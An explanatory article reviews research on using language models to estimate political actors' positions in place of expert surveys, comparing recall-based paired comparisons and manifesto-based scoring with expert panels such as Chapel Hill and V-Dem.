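# Can language models stand in for expert panels when estimating political actors' positions?

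## What expert panels estimate and what a model would have to replace

In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists to score political actors on defined scales and usually report the mean of their answers. Political scientists, forecasters and policy analysts use such panels. An analyst trying to predict what will happen to a bill, for example, might have to consider about twenty actors, including ministries, parties, industry associations and campaign groups. The analyst needs to know each actor's position, how much it cares about the bill, how much influence it has and how far it would compromise. That makes about eighty numbers, and few people know all twenty actors well enough to supply them. Researchers have therefore begun to ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for these numbers.

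In *Expert- And LLM-Generated Data Inputs for the Prediction of Public Policies*, Sprinz and Zolotov studied a case of this size, the German federal government's payments for forest ecosystem services (benefits that forests provide, such as stored carbon). The current payments expire in 2026. The open questions were whether the scheme would change in scope or lapse, whether its requirements would change, and whether the state would pay for results instead of actions. They collected their data in autumn 2025, before formal negotiations began. They count more than eighty inputs per issue for twenty or more actors. Position, salience and influence account for sixty of the eighty, and the rest measure flexibility, roughly an actor's readiness to move, which their negotiation model also needs. Experts who can supply such data are scarce and expensive, and often need a long lead time. Their scarcity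 also makes it hard for a second team to repeat the exercise.

### Position, salience and influence

A position is the point on a policy scale that an actor wants, or that someone judges it to want. Salience is how much the actor cares about one issue compared with the other issues it faces. Influence is the means the actor has to affect the outcome, whether or not it uses them.

An actor's position, its influence and how much it cares about an issue can vary independently, as an invented example shows. On a scale from 0 (the state pays forest owners only for what they do) to 100 (it pays only for results), an owners' association might want 10, care about this more than anything else on its agenda, and have moderate influence. A finance ministry might want 80 and have the power to stop the scheme, but give it little thought because it is busy with the rest of the budget. An analyst who knew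 only the two positions, or only the positions and the influence, could not see why the association might win.

Researchers cannot directly observe a political actor's true position. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) defines a party's true position as the one that motivates its leaders' actions in government, in opposition and in coalition talks. That position exists only in politicians' minds, and they may have strategic reasons to say or publish something else. So researchers can only check one estimate against another, such as a model's score against the experts' mean, or the experts' mean against a score from a hand-coded party manifesto.

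When a model is compared with an expert panel, the panel's scores serve as the benchmark, but they are estimates too. If the model and the panel agree, they are probably measuring the same thing, though both scores could also reflect the same mistaken reputation. If they disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong. Model scores can also correlate highly with benchmark scores despite an offset, the average signed difference between the two. For example, a model that placed every party two points to the left of the panel's score would still correlate perfectly with the panel.

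### How an expert survey works

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey is the longest-running expert survey of party positions in Europe, with seven waves between 1999 and 2024. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest wave, in which 609 political scientists who specialise in parties and European integration placed the leaderships of 279 parties in 31 countries. Luxembourg is missing because too few experts there completed the survey. Each expert scores the parties of one country on scales with a description at either end. On one question added in 2024, 0 means that a party wants an independent judiciary and 10 means that it wants the government to have influence over the judiciary. A party's score is the mean of its experts' scores. Rovny and colleagues point out that researchers who estimate party positions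 with language models still use Chapel Hill as their standard benchmark.

Experts' placements of the same party vary considerably around the mean. Benoit and colleagues give a median of 12 experts per party for the Chapel Hill series and 16 for an earlier survey that Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver ran in the early 2000s. On the 1–20 scales of the Benoit-Laver survey, the median standard deviation among experts was 3.3, which describes how far individual experts typically sit from the mean. The median standard error was 0.75, which describes how far the mean would typically move if a different sample of experts had answered, and implies a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 points on either side. Some of the spread comes from real disagreement about the party, and some from experts' different frames of reference when using the scale.

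Because the experts differ this much, a model could easily pass for one of them. A score three points from the mean would look like an ordinary respondent's, so Benoit and colleagues call that kind of test "a very soft target". The panel's mean is harder to replace, and a second human panel would not reproduce it exactly either.

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, surveys experts about countries' institutions, not actors' positions. It is relevant here because it does more with expert disagreement than average the answers. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 5,000 experts contribute. The project aims for at least five experts on every indicator in every country and year, including at least three nationals or permanent residents. It avoids recruiting people with close ties to parties or senior officials. In one typical question, experts rate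 violence between civilians around an election from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (peaceful).

On such a scale, one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". V-Dem handles this with an item response model, a statistical technique from educational testing. The model assumes that peacefulness varies along a smooth underlying scale, and that each expert has personal cut-points on it at which a 1 becomes a 2, a 2 becomes a 3, and so on. Suppose two experts perceive the same election in the same way, but the strict one answers 1 and the lenient one answers 2. A plain average gives 1.5, as if they disagreed about the election. The item response model uses the pattern of both experts' other scores to estimate that the strict expert's cut-points are higher, so both answers can count as evidence for the same level of peacefulness. It also estimates how reliable each expert is, gives less weight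 to the erratic ones, and provides an uncertainty interval for the result.

The experts must have scored something in common for any of this to work. About 12 percent of V-Dem's experts score more than one country over a long period, which links the panels. Many also score anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical cases. Everyone who scores a vignette has the same information about it, so differences in scores mostly reflect differences in how people use the scale.

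### Where human panels go wrong

Experts know large parties much better than small ones. Of the 58 specialists who answered the Benoit-Laver survey for the United Kingdom, between 54 and 58 scored the Conservatives, depending on the issue. Only 44 scored Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, on economic policy, and 29 on immigration. Benoit and colleagues note that a blank can mean either that the expert thinks the party has no policy or that the expert does not know what it is. Published datasets usually leave the blanks out, so a mean based on half the panel looks the same as one based on all of it. Gemenis and Van Ham (2014) found that uneven knowledge also contributes to placements too close to the centre, a finding that *Anchoring the Experts* takes up. V-Dem has the same problem with small and under-studied countries, where it cannot always find five experts and sometimes asks one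 person to complete every survey. An analyst placing twenty actors on one bill should expect larger gaps in expert knowledge, since most of those actors will be less familiar than a national party.

Experts' own politics can also affect their estimates. Curini (2010), in *Experts' political preferences and their impact on ideological bias*, estimated the ideological leanings of the Benoit-Laver respondents from their answers and found evidence of bias in almost 16 percent of the cases analysed. The bias affected placements on the general left-right scale, especially those of right-wing parties. It was negligible on more specific policy questions, so it may matter less when estimating positions on a single bill.

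More recent work puts a size on the problem. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (2025), de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues used placements of 434 parties by 666 experts in Europe, the Americas, Israel and Australia. All the experts had also placed three hypothetical parties, so the researchers could separate the way a person uses the scale from the position of the party. Their model is

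Y = α + βX + ε

where Y is an expert's placement of a party, X is the party's position on a common scale, and ε is error. The term α is the expert's shift, negative for someone who places every party too far left. The term β is the stretch, greater than 1 for someone who exaggerates the distances between parties. Israeli experts had an average stretch of 1.17, so a placement of 1.0 by one of them corrects to about 0.85.

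North American experts placed parties further left than the common scale by about 17 percent of the standard deviation of party positions, and Latin American experts placed them further right by about 11 percent. Experts' own ideology had a smaller effect. Right-leaning experts placed parties slightly further left than left-leaning ones did, and the predicted gap between experts at the two ends of the spectrum was under 9 percent of the range of observed shifts. Raw and corrected party scores correlated at 0.992, but the correction could still matter for an individual party, since the largest was about a tenth of the full scale. The method can't correct an error that all the experts share, because it removes only the differences between them.

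Little and Meng (2024) raised a different criticism of V-Dem, arguing that experts who believe democracy is declining worldwide rate their own countries lower as a result. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues surveyed 334 V-Dem experts in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025) and found that 88 percent thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Those with darker views of the world also tended to have darker views of their own country, but either view could influence the other.

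To find out, the researchers asked about half of the experts about the world first and the others about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the world-first group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, not a statistically significant difference. The same change of order did lower ratings of local restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep general pessimism out of their judgments about their own subject. That seems a little generous, because the confidence interval for democracy (−0.11 to 0.02) includes a drop as large as the one for restaurants. Their better evidence comes from scores the experts had already given. If the experts had been as optimistic about the past decade of global democracy as they were pessimistic, the predicted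 change in a typical indicator would have moved from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pessimism bias is still only suspected, and if it exists it is probably small.

Later events can also affect how experts judge earlier years. V-Dem records when each expert entered each score, and Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, used those timestamps to test whether dramatic events just before the scoring affected how experts rated the past. They did, but the effect was small and appeared mainly on indicators directly related to the event.

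### Ways of using a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The user then supplies a prompt, which can include a question, a scale and any documents, and the model generates its answer fragment by fragment. This step involves some randomness, which users can often reduce. Benoit and colleagues set the randomness to the minimum and still saw small differences between runs. If the prompt includes no documents, anything the model produces about an actor comes from its training data, which contain little or nothing after a date known as the training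 cutoff.

The simplest use is recall-based scoring, in which the analyst names an actor, describes the scale and asks the model for a number without giving it any documents. This comes closest to the human survey, since Chapel Hill's experts also answer from general knowledge. It is less reliable for actors about whom little has been published. It is also vulnerable to leakage, in which the model can match the benchmark without estimating positions independently because its training data included the published expert scores or material derived from them.

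In text-based scoring, the analyst gives the model an actor's documents, such as a manifesto or a consultation response, and asks it to score only the positions stated in them. This replaces hand-coding of texts more directly than it replaces an expert panel, since experts can also draw on how an actor has voted or bargained, not just on what the actor chose to publish.

The model can also be told to answer as a described person, such as a 60-year-old forest owner in Bavaria. This instruction is called a persona prompt. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model produces under many such prompts, in place of human respondents. It stands in for an opinion poll of a group's members, so it estimates what the members think, which may differ from what their association's leadership will fight for.

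Persona prompts can also describe specialists. An analyst can ask the model to answer as a scholar of German forest policy, then as a former ministry official, and average the scores as if they came from a panel. But sixteen such answers all draw on the same training, while sixteen human experts have learned about the actor at least partly from different sources.

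## Scoring actors from what the model remembers about them

In recall-based scoring, researchers either ask the model for an actor's score on the scale the human experts used, or name two actors and ask which is further along that scale.

### Asking for a number

The first procedure copies the expert survey. The analyst takes the survey's question with the descriptions of both ends of the scale, adds the actor's name, its country and a date, and asks the model for only a number. Each actor gets a separate question, so scoring twenty actors on one issue takes twenty questions. The analyst can repeat each question, or put it to several models, and average the answers.

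*Can ChatGPT accurately identify the position of parties?* (Bol and Bono, 2025) compared ChatGPT's scores for French parties with those of local experts, using questions from the Chapel Hill survey. Both sets of scores were collected at the same time, around the 2024 European election, so ChatGPT could not have learned these experts' answers in training. Its scores were generally close to theirs on the issues that dominate French politics, such as left-right placement, European integration and immigration. They were less accurate on the free market, asylum policy and urban-rural interests, and on features of the parties themselves, such as how internally divided they are or how far they blur their positions. Immigration and asylum are closely related, so accuracy on a prominent issue does not guarantee accuracy on a narrower, related one, and most bills concern narrower issues.

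The wording of the scale also affects the scores. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used models to score parties and public figures in the Middle East and North Africa from −10 to +10 on sixteen dimensions, including economic policy and posture toward Iran. Adding written definitions to dimensions first scored without them moved scores by 1.8 points on average and narrowed the average gap between two models scoring the same actor from 2.81 to 2.50 points. The narrower gap suggests that the definitions made the scale clearer rather than only shifting the scores.

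Gara also leaves a score blank where a dimension does not apply to an actor, because a zero would put the actor in the middle of a dispute it takes no part in. Similarly, a model that must score every actor on a bill may give 50 out of 100 both to a group that wants a compromise and to one that has never thought about the bill.

A model's score is only useful if it means the same thing as an expert's score. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on how much of their manifestos eight large parties in Japan and South Korea gave to an issue, not on the parties' positions on it. When the models rated one party on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "core priority", they were right 22.4 percent of the time. Always choosing the lowest level would have been right 37.9 percent of the time. But when they compared a country's four parties and picked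 the one that emphasized the issue most, they were right 58.1 percent of the time, against 22.2 percent for the best fixed guess.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that a model can learn the order without the level because people write "this party cares more about welfare than its rivals" far more often than they write down an amount. That is plausible, but their test was also hard. The top level stood for more than 10 percent of the manifesto, and the question described the levels only in words, so the models also had to guess the cutoffs between them.

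### Asking which of two actors is further along

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) developed the second procedure on members of the US Senate in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the names, parties and states of two senators and asked which was more conservative, repeating this for all 5,151 possible pairs. They used pairs rather than a single ranked list, which would have been quicker, because ChatGPT often left senators out of the list, changed the order when asked again, or refused to produce one.

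The answers are just a long list of winners. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns them into scores. It gives each actor i a score s, and assumes that

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

The fraction on the left is the odds that i beats j, and its natural logarithm is the log odds. If i wins nine comparisons in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Three wins in four give a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and an even split gives a gap of 0. A computer then searches for the scores that make the observed winners most probable. When two actors tie, researchers can credit each with half a win.

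Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the researcher can set zero anywhere, for example at the average actor. The scores are in log odds, not points on the survey's scale, so an analyst who needs positions from 0 to 100 must calibrate them against a few actors whom people have already placed on that scale.

A model usually gives the same answer when asked the same question again, so the nine wins in ten don't come from repetition. When Wu and colleagues ran all their comparisons three times, the resulting scales correlated at 0.997 or higher. Asking one question ten times would typically produce ten wins, and no finite gap between two actors' scores would fit ten wins and no losses.

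The information comes from comparing each actor with many others. Suppose ten ministries all sit at the same point on a scale. The model places association A further along than nine of them, and association B further along than five. A then scores 2.2 above the ministries and B scores the same as them, so A is 2.2 ahead of B even though the model has not compared the two directly.

The distances therefore depend on the model being a little inconsistent. If it ordered every actor with perfect consistency, the top actor would win every comparison, and the fit would keep improving however high that actor's score rose, unless the software added an extra assumption. Real answers contain upsets, mostly between actors that are close together, and the fit uses these to estimate how close they are. A sample of a hundred or more actors produces plenty of upsets. Twenty actors make only 190 pairs, with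 nineteen opponents each, so an analyst working on one bill could get a sound order but quite rough distances.

Wu and colleagues compared their scale with DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale of US legislators, which is based on recorded votes. The two scales correlated at 0.967 across all senators, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from telling the two parties apart, which is easy. Where the scales differed, the model's was sometimes better. It ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator, as political activists do, while DW-NOMINATE puts him nearer the centre because he occasionally votes against the Democrats.

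The procedure also works on single issues. On a scale of support for gun control, Sanders fell in the middle of the Democrats. The scores also predicted senators' votes on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, which were cast after GPT-3.5's training data ended.

### European parties from their names alone

European party systems are harder, since many more parties have to fit on one line. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the names of two parties in their original languages, with their countries, and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. They compared every pair of parties, including pairs from different countries, around each of the nine European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019. They asked each question seven times, kept the most common answer and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Repeated answers agreed 93.23 percent of the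 time.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the main analysis in September 2026 with all 347,801 pairs and three current models. GPT-6 Luna is a mid-tier commercial model from OpenAI. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model whose parameters anyone can download. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, chooses from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability to each, instead of writing text. The table shows how closely each model's scale correlates with expert placements and with scores that human coders derived from party manifestos.

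| Model | Experts, average of eight election years | Experts, 2019 | Manifestos, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.772 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.844 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| JEV | 0.877 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The difference between JEV and GPT-6 Luna was within the margin of error in every year. Qwen3.8-27B did no better than GPT-3.5 despite being about three years newer. A small model probably retains less about minor parties, even if it reasons well.

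When a model reports probabilities, they can also help judge how far apart two parties are. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were of little use for this because 74 percent were below 0.01 or above 0.99, even though many of the parties must be close together. The figure was 18 percent for JEV and 16 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen, which had the fewest extreme probabilities, agreed least with the experts. The order of the names can also affect a model's answers. Denney and DiGiuseppe showed each pair in one fixed order, as in the original study, and GPT-6 Luna picked the party listed second more often than the expert placements implied. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions but should cancel most of this effect.

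Every model agreed more with the experts than with the manifesto scores. Di Leo and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a party by name reports the party's reputation, as experts and voters also tend to do, and that the model and the experts may share biases. Reputations change slowly, and GPT-3.5 was no better than the existing measures at tracking how parties moved from one election to the next. Models will probably have the same trouble with a ministry that changed its position last month.

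Giving the models the manifestos might not have helped, at least with early models. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on manifestos from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They split 84 manifestos into 140,432 fragments and had the models assign each fragment to a policy category, as Caliskan and colleagues describe in a 2024 working paper. A manifesto's score was the percentage of right-wing fragments minus the percentage of left-wing ones. The models' scores were on average 73.64 percent less extreme than the human coders' scores.

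The set-up may explain part of that gap. The models saw each fragment alone, while the human coders could read what came before it, and a fragment that a model cannot classify pulls the score toward zero. Caliskan and colleagues also treat the human codes as correct in the comparison, although they found mistakes in them. Still, their result is a useful warning about the correlations in the table, which would be the same if all the models' scores shrank toward the centre by the same proportion or shifted by the same amount.

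### US agencies and the 2025 layoffs

The studies so far scored parties and politicians that human experts could also have scored. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) examines a case in which it was too late to survey experts. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began mass layoffs across the US federal government, and researchers wanted to know whether an agency's political reputation predicted layoffs there. The latest survey of agencies' reputations dated from 2014, when over 1,500 federal executives answered questions that included whether certain agencies leaned liberal, conservative or neither. A new survey could not recover what officials had thought before the layoffs, because they now knew which agencies had lost staff.

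Wu used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, all released before the layoffs began. Other researchers can download the models' parameters and run the same versions. Wu had each model compare all 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies three times and pick the agency in each pair that people perceived as more liberal. Llama's scores placed the Environmental Protection Agency among the most liberal agencies and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, among the most conservative.

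The scores correlated with the 2014 survey at 0.90 for Llama, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral. The models correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.92. Mistral and Phi-4 each agreed more closely with both of the other models than with the officials surveyed, so averaging the three would not remove any errors they share.

Wu tested the link with the layoffs using a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each factor. The outcome was whether an agency had forced layoffs by 12 May 2025, and the factors were its ideology score, budget and number of staff. Whichever model's scores Wu used, more liberal agencies were significantly more likely to have had layoffs, and budget and staff made no significant difference. The political scientist Adam Bonica had earlier found the same using the 2014 survey. This agreement is reassuring about the scores, but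 it also means they added little to the old survey on this question.

Wu also had Llama compare the agencies on which one people were more likely to see as producing or spreading knowledge or supporting institutions that do, which no survey had covered. Wu chose this measure because Curtis Yarvin, a far-right writer whom Vice President JD Vance has cited, attacks universities, the media and the civil service as a single "Cathedral" that decides what counts as knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education scored among the highest. Agencies with high scores were more likely to have had layoffs, even when Wu held ideology constant using either the model's scores or the 2014 survey. Wu does not claim that this association is causal.

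Wu uses this case to derive a two-part test for when a model may replace an expert survey. First, theory or real-world evidence must give a strong reason to think the trait matters for the outcome. Second, there must be an obstacle to running the survey now, but it must have been possible to run it before the event. If nobody could have surveyed the relevant people even then, the training data probably contain too little about the trait.

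The first condition makes it harder for a researcher to try one prompt after another until some score happens to predict the outcome, but it doesn't rule this out. A training cutoff before the layoffs prevents the model from using hindsight, but Wu chose what to measure after the layoffs had begun. The knowledge scores also have no human benchmark, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the ideology scores.

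Analysts studying a pending bill often wouldn't meet the second condition, because they can still ask experts. But Wu accepts lack of time as an obstacle, so a negotiation that opens next week might qualify. If a survey is possible, Wu suggests using the model to pilot it, for example to find ambiguous questions before paying people to answer them.

### Small, new and non-European actors

Experts skip actors they do not know, and Wu counts the model's more even coverage as an advantage. In the 2014 survey, officials were asked only about the three agencies they worked with most and a random selection of others, while a model will produce scores for all 123. But Wu warns that these scores can be systematically wrong for agencies that seldom appear in the model's training data.

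Attia and Chudziak dropped smaller parties from their study after a pilot showed that the models' knowledge of them was sparse and unreliable. Even for the largest parties, the seven models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer, though all had the same instruction to do so instead of guessing. Claude Sonnet declined to place a party in 54 percent of cases and was right in about 45 percent of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash never declined and was right in about 26 percent of cases. Claude may simply have answered the easier questions, but an analyst would want that, since the unanswered cases show where to consult a human expert.

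Denney and DiGiuseppe's data give a rough estimate of the loss of accuracy. They divided the European parties by whether the Chapel Hill survey covered them in a given year, and used manifesto scores as the benchmark for both groups. JEV's scale correlated with the manifesto scores at 0.618 for the covered parties and 0.469 for the others. Most of the omitted parties were in countries that the survey did not cover that year, so JEV may have had less information about them to learn from. It may also have learned the published expert scores for the covered parties.

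Bol and Bono list the ability to score new parties as one of ChatGPT's advantages, but this can only apply to parties that people had written about before the training cutoff. For a newer party, the model has only the name to go on unless it searches for documents, which makes this text-based scoring. Di Leo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did equally well on party positions dated after its training data ended, but this is probably because established parties seldom change their positions much. They warn that models tend to give implausible answers with great confidence where information is scarce.

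Outside Europe and North America, researchers often have no benchmark that would reveal such errors. Gara had nine models from eight laboratories score 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa, many of which have never published a Western-style manifesto or fought a competitive election. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but no panel of human experts has yet scored the same parties. Gara points out that the models learned from overlapping and probably English-heavy sources, so they could agree because they share a mistake.

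The models disagreed most about parties that had overthrown one regime and were now defending another. The question was where the party stood toward the state's foundational order, and models that agreed on the facts disagreed about which regime's order that was. A clearer definition cannot settle this, because choosing the regime is itself a political judgment, and human experts would probably disagree about it too.

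### Scores without a source

A critic can dispute a score based on a manifesto by pointing to a passage, but a score from a model's memory comes with no text to check. Di Leo and colleagues concede that tracing which sources a model drew on is impossible in practice. If an industry association complains that an analyst has put it at 20 when it belongs at 45, the analyst can't show where the 20 came from.

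Chapel Hill's experts also answer from memory, without citing a document for each placement, so a lack of documents is not by itself a reason to accept expert surveys and reject recall-based scoring. But a survey organiser can choose experts who know the actor, and can later ask them what a score was based on. An expert might name a speech that the organiser can then read. A model will also give reasons when asked, but it composes them at that point, and they may have played no part in producing the score.

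Models do have an advantage in repeatability. Wu chose models with downloadable parameters partly because an earlier study had scored the same kind of agencies with an unknown version of GPT-4 that may no longer be available. Another team can rerun Wu's comparisons with the same files and prompts, but can't consult the officials of 2014 as they were then.

Evidence can also refute a whole set of remembered scores, as the later vote on gun control could have done for the Senate scale. A single actor's score is much harder to test this way. Comparing several models is the easiest check, but it may miss many errors. In an early pilot, Gara had a model rescore the same actors from cited documents, and the scores changed more than they did when Gara switched models. If a forecast depends on one ministry's position, the analyst should look for a document that supports the score before relying on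 it.

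## Scoring actors from the documents they publish

The main difficulty in text-based scoring is that a manifesto can run to more than 150 pages but cover a given issue in only a sentence or two. Some researchers have the model score every sentence and then average the scores. Others have it summarize the passages about one issue and then score the summary.

### Scoring every sentence

Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models one sentence at a time and asked where it stood on a scale from 0 to 100. The models could answer "NA" if the sentence had nothing to do with the issue. The document's position is the mean of the numerical scores, so sentences on other subjects don't count. Suppose an energy company's consultation response has 60 sentences, and only four concern a subsidy. If those four score 80, 90, 70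 and 40, the response scores 70. If the model had to give a neutral 50 to each of the other 56 sentences, the response would score about 51.

One test resembles estimating actors' positions on a bill. The models scored 36 speeches, in their ten original languages, from a European Parliament debate on how quickly to end state subsidies for uncompetitive coal mines. The prompt explained the proposal and listed typical arguments on each side, such as energy security for keeping the mines open. The benchmark was the scores that paid online workers had given to official translations of the speeches. The best models' scores correlated highly with the workers' scores, even among speakers who later voted the same way.

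Le Mens and Gallego also placed tweets by members of the US Congress, British party manifestos, and nearly all US senators, using 100 tweets from each senator. The best models' scores correlated with the benchmarks at above 0.90, including for the senators, where the benchmark was recorded votes. As with scores from memory, part of the correlation comes from telling two parties apart. GPT-4o's scores for individual tweets correlated with human ratings at 0.92 overall, but at 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'.

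A model that sees one sentence at a time can miss context, so Le Mens and Gallego also tried giving it all the text in one prompt. This made little difference for the senators. For the manifestos, overall results were similar on economic policy and worse on social policy, and on both the model was worse at distinguishing manifestos from the same party in different years. The human coders had also worked sentence by sentence, and Le Mens and Gallego suspect that models match people better when they follow the same procedure. If so, the advantage of single sentences may come more from how the benchmark was made than from a more accurate reading of where the parties stood.

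### Summarizing each issue first

Benoit and colleagues developed the second method on 235 party manifestos in 21 languages, from elections between 1989 and 2019. They wanted to estimate the parties' positions on six issues: taxes versus public spending, social questions such as abortion and gay rights, immigration, the European Union, the environment, and the decentralization of power to regions.

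Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each read every manifesto in its original language and wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words on each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries, producing nine scores per manifesto and issue. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with a written description of every point. On immigration, 1 meant few restrictions and high levels of immigration, 4 meant a mix of openness and control, such as a points-based system with selective refugee intake, and 7 meant strict border controls and minimal refugee intake. The models were instructed to answer "NA" if the text gave no clear position.

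The researchers then repeated the scoring with three example summaries in the prompt, one each from the left, centre and right of the scale, along with the scores experts had given those parties. This produced nine more scores, and the final estimate was the mean of all eighteen, although the examples made almost no difference.

The summaries made a large difference in a pilot on 16 manifestos. When the models scored the full text directly, Claude answered "NA" in 46 percent of cases, up from 5 percent with summaries, and GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Gemini's correlation hardly changed, but Gemini also left many more blanks. A seven-point scale with every point described worked better than the Chapel Hill survey's eleven-point scale, which describes only the two ends. Small changes in the instructions, such as telling the model that it was a professor of economics,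 rarely changed a score, and when they did, the difference was almost always one point.

Newer models probably lose less when they read a long document directly. The summary would still be worth keeping, because an analyst who doesn't read Hungarian can use it to check what a Hungarian party's score is based on, and a critic can point to something the summary left out.

### How well the scores hold up

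The table shows how the estimates correlated with the means of expert surveys and with the estimates from a second full run, which used newer versions of two of the models about three months later. Benoit and colleagues also repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, three models whose parameters anyone can download.

| Issue | Commercial models and experts | Downloadable models and experts | First and second runs |
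|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes versus spending | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.97 |
| Social questions | 0.92 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.97 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.96 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.98 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.92 |
| Decentralization | 0.49 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.69 |

On the first four issues, the commercial models agreed with the experts about as well as two halves of a human panel agree with each other. Removing party names from the summaries barely changed the scores, so they don't seem to depend much on the models recognizing the party. The downloadable models did only slightly worse on most issues, which is a small loss in exchange for repeatability.

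Individual scores were also consistent across models. Agreement on the same four issues ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Benoit and colleagues contrast this with 0.3 to 0.5 for people trained to code manifestos by hand. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human coders had the different and more detailed task of choosing a category for each fragment of text.

They then tried the method on the policy agreements of 23 coalition governments, for which no expert scores exist. Most theories of coalition bargaining predict that the agreed policy will lie between the positions of the member parties. If one party wants a 3 and its partner a 5, both would prefer a 5 to a 6, so neither has a reason to agree to a 6. The models' estimates fell within the members' range 64 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for estimates from hand-coding. On decentralization,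 hand-coding did better, with 61 percent compared with the models' 43 percent.

These figures favour the models, but they are weaker evidence than the correlations with experts. Nobody knows how many of the agreements really lay within the range, and some may have fallen outside it because the partners dropped promises they couldn't keep. The collection also lacked some members' manifestos, which can make the range look narrower than it was.

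Using the commercial models cost about $1,100 and took three days. Benoit and colleagues estimate that expert surveys of the same parties would cost about $525,000, but they seem to count an hour of each expert's time for every party. Since an expert normally scores all of a country's parties in one survey, the real cost is probably several times lower, though still far above $1,100.

### Why decentralization was different

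Experts placed parties across the whole decentralization scale, from those that would hand power to the regions to those that would keep it in the capital. But nearly all the manifestos favour some decentralization. The Manifesto Project's human coders also found very few passages in favour of centralization, so the models were probably not overlooking such passages.

When nearly every text belongs in the same part of the scale, small errors can change the order of the parties. If the true scores all lie between 2 and 3, an error of half a point can move a party past most of the others. The same error would hardly affect the order if the scores ranged from 1 to 7. This helps explain why the models agreed less with one another on decentralization, and why their two runs correlated at only 0.69.

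Benoit and colleagues conclude that experts know things about these parties that the parties leave out of their manifestos. A party that wants a strong central government has little to gain from telling regional voters so, but its record in office may make its view obvious to a specialist. The same pattern appears in a milder form on the environment, since few parties campaign against protecting it. Estimates based on manifestos are therefore likely to be less reliable wherever one side of an issue is embarrassing to defend in public. That could include many narrower questions, such as whether to weaken inspections or cut a popular grant.

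### Stated positions and likely behaviour

Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, looked more closely at environmental policy. They collected 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, from parties in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Spain and from the European party families. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each sentence separately on environmental protection and on climate change, from 0 for opposition to 5 for making the issue central to the programme. The models also had to quote the words that supported each score. Corti and Siraj averaged the results and compared the averages for 25 parties with the 2024 Chapel Hill survey.

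The models ranked the parties in much the same order as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. But on average they placed the parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on the first scale and 0.83 points greener on the second. The average gap on environmental protection, ignoring direction, was 0.82 points. This is only slightly more than 0.74, so the models must have placed most parties greener than the experts did.

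Corti and Siraj attribute the shift mainly to the difference between promises and behaviour. Parties write manifestos to win votes, while experts also consider what parties have done. This fits what Benoit and colleagues found, but the size of the shift also depended on the model. On environmental protection, Claude's scores were 0.48 points above the experts', while GPT-4o's and Gemini's were 0.87 above. All three models read the same sentences, so the parties' exaggeration cannot explain the difference between the models.

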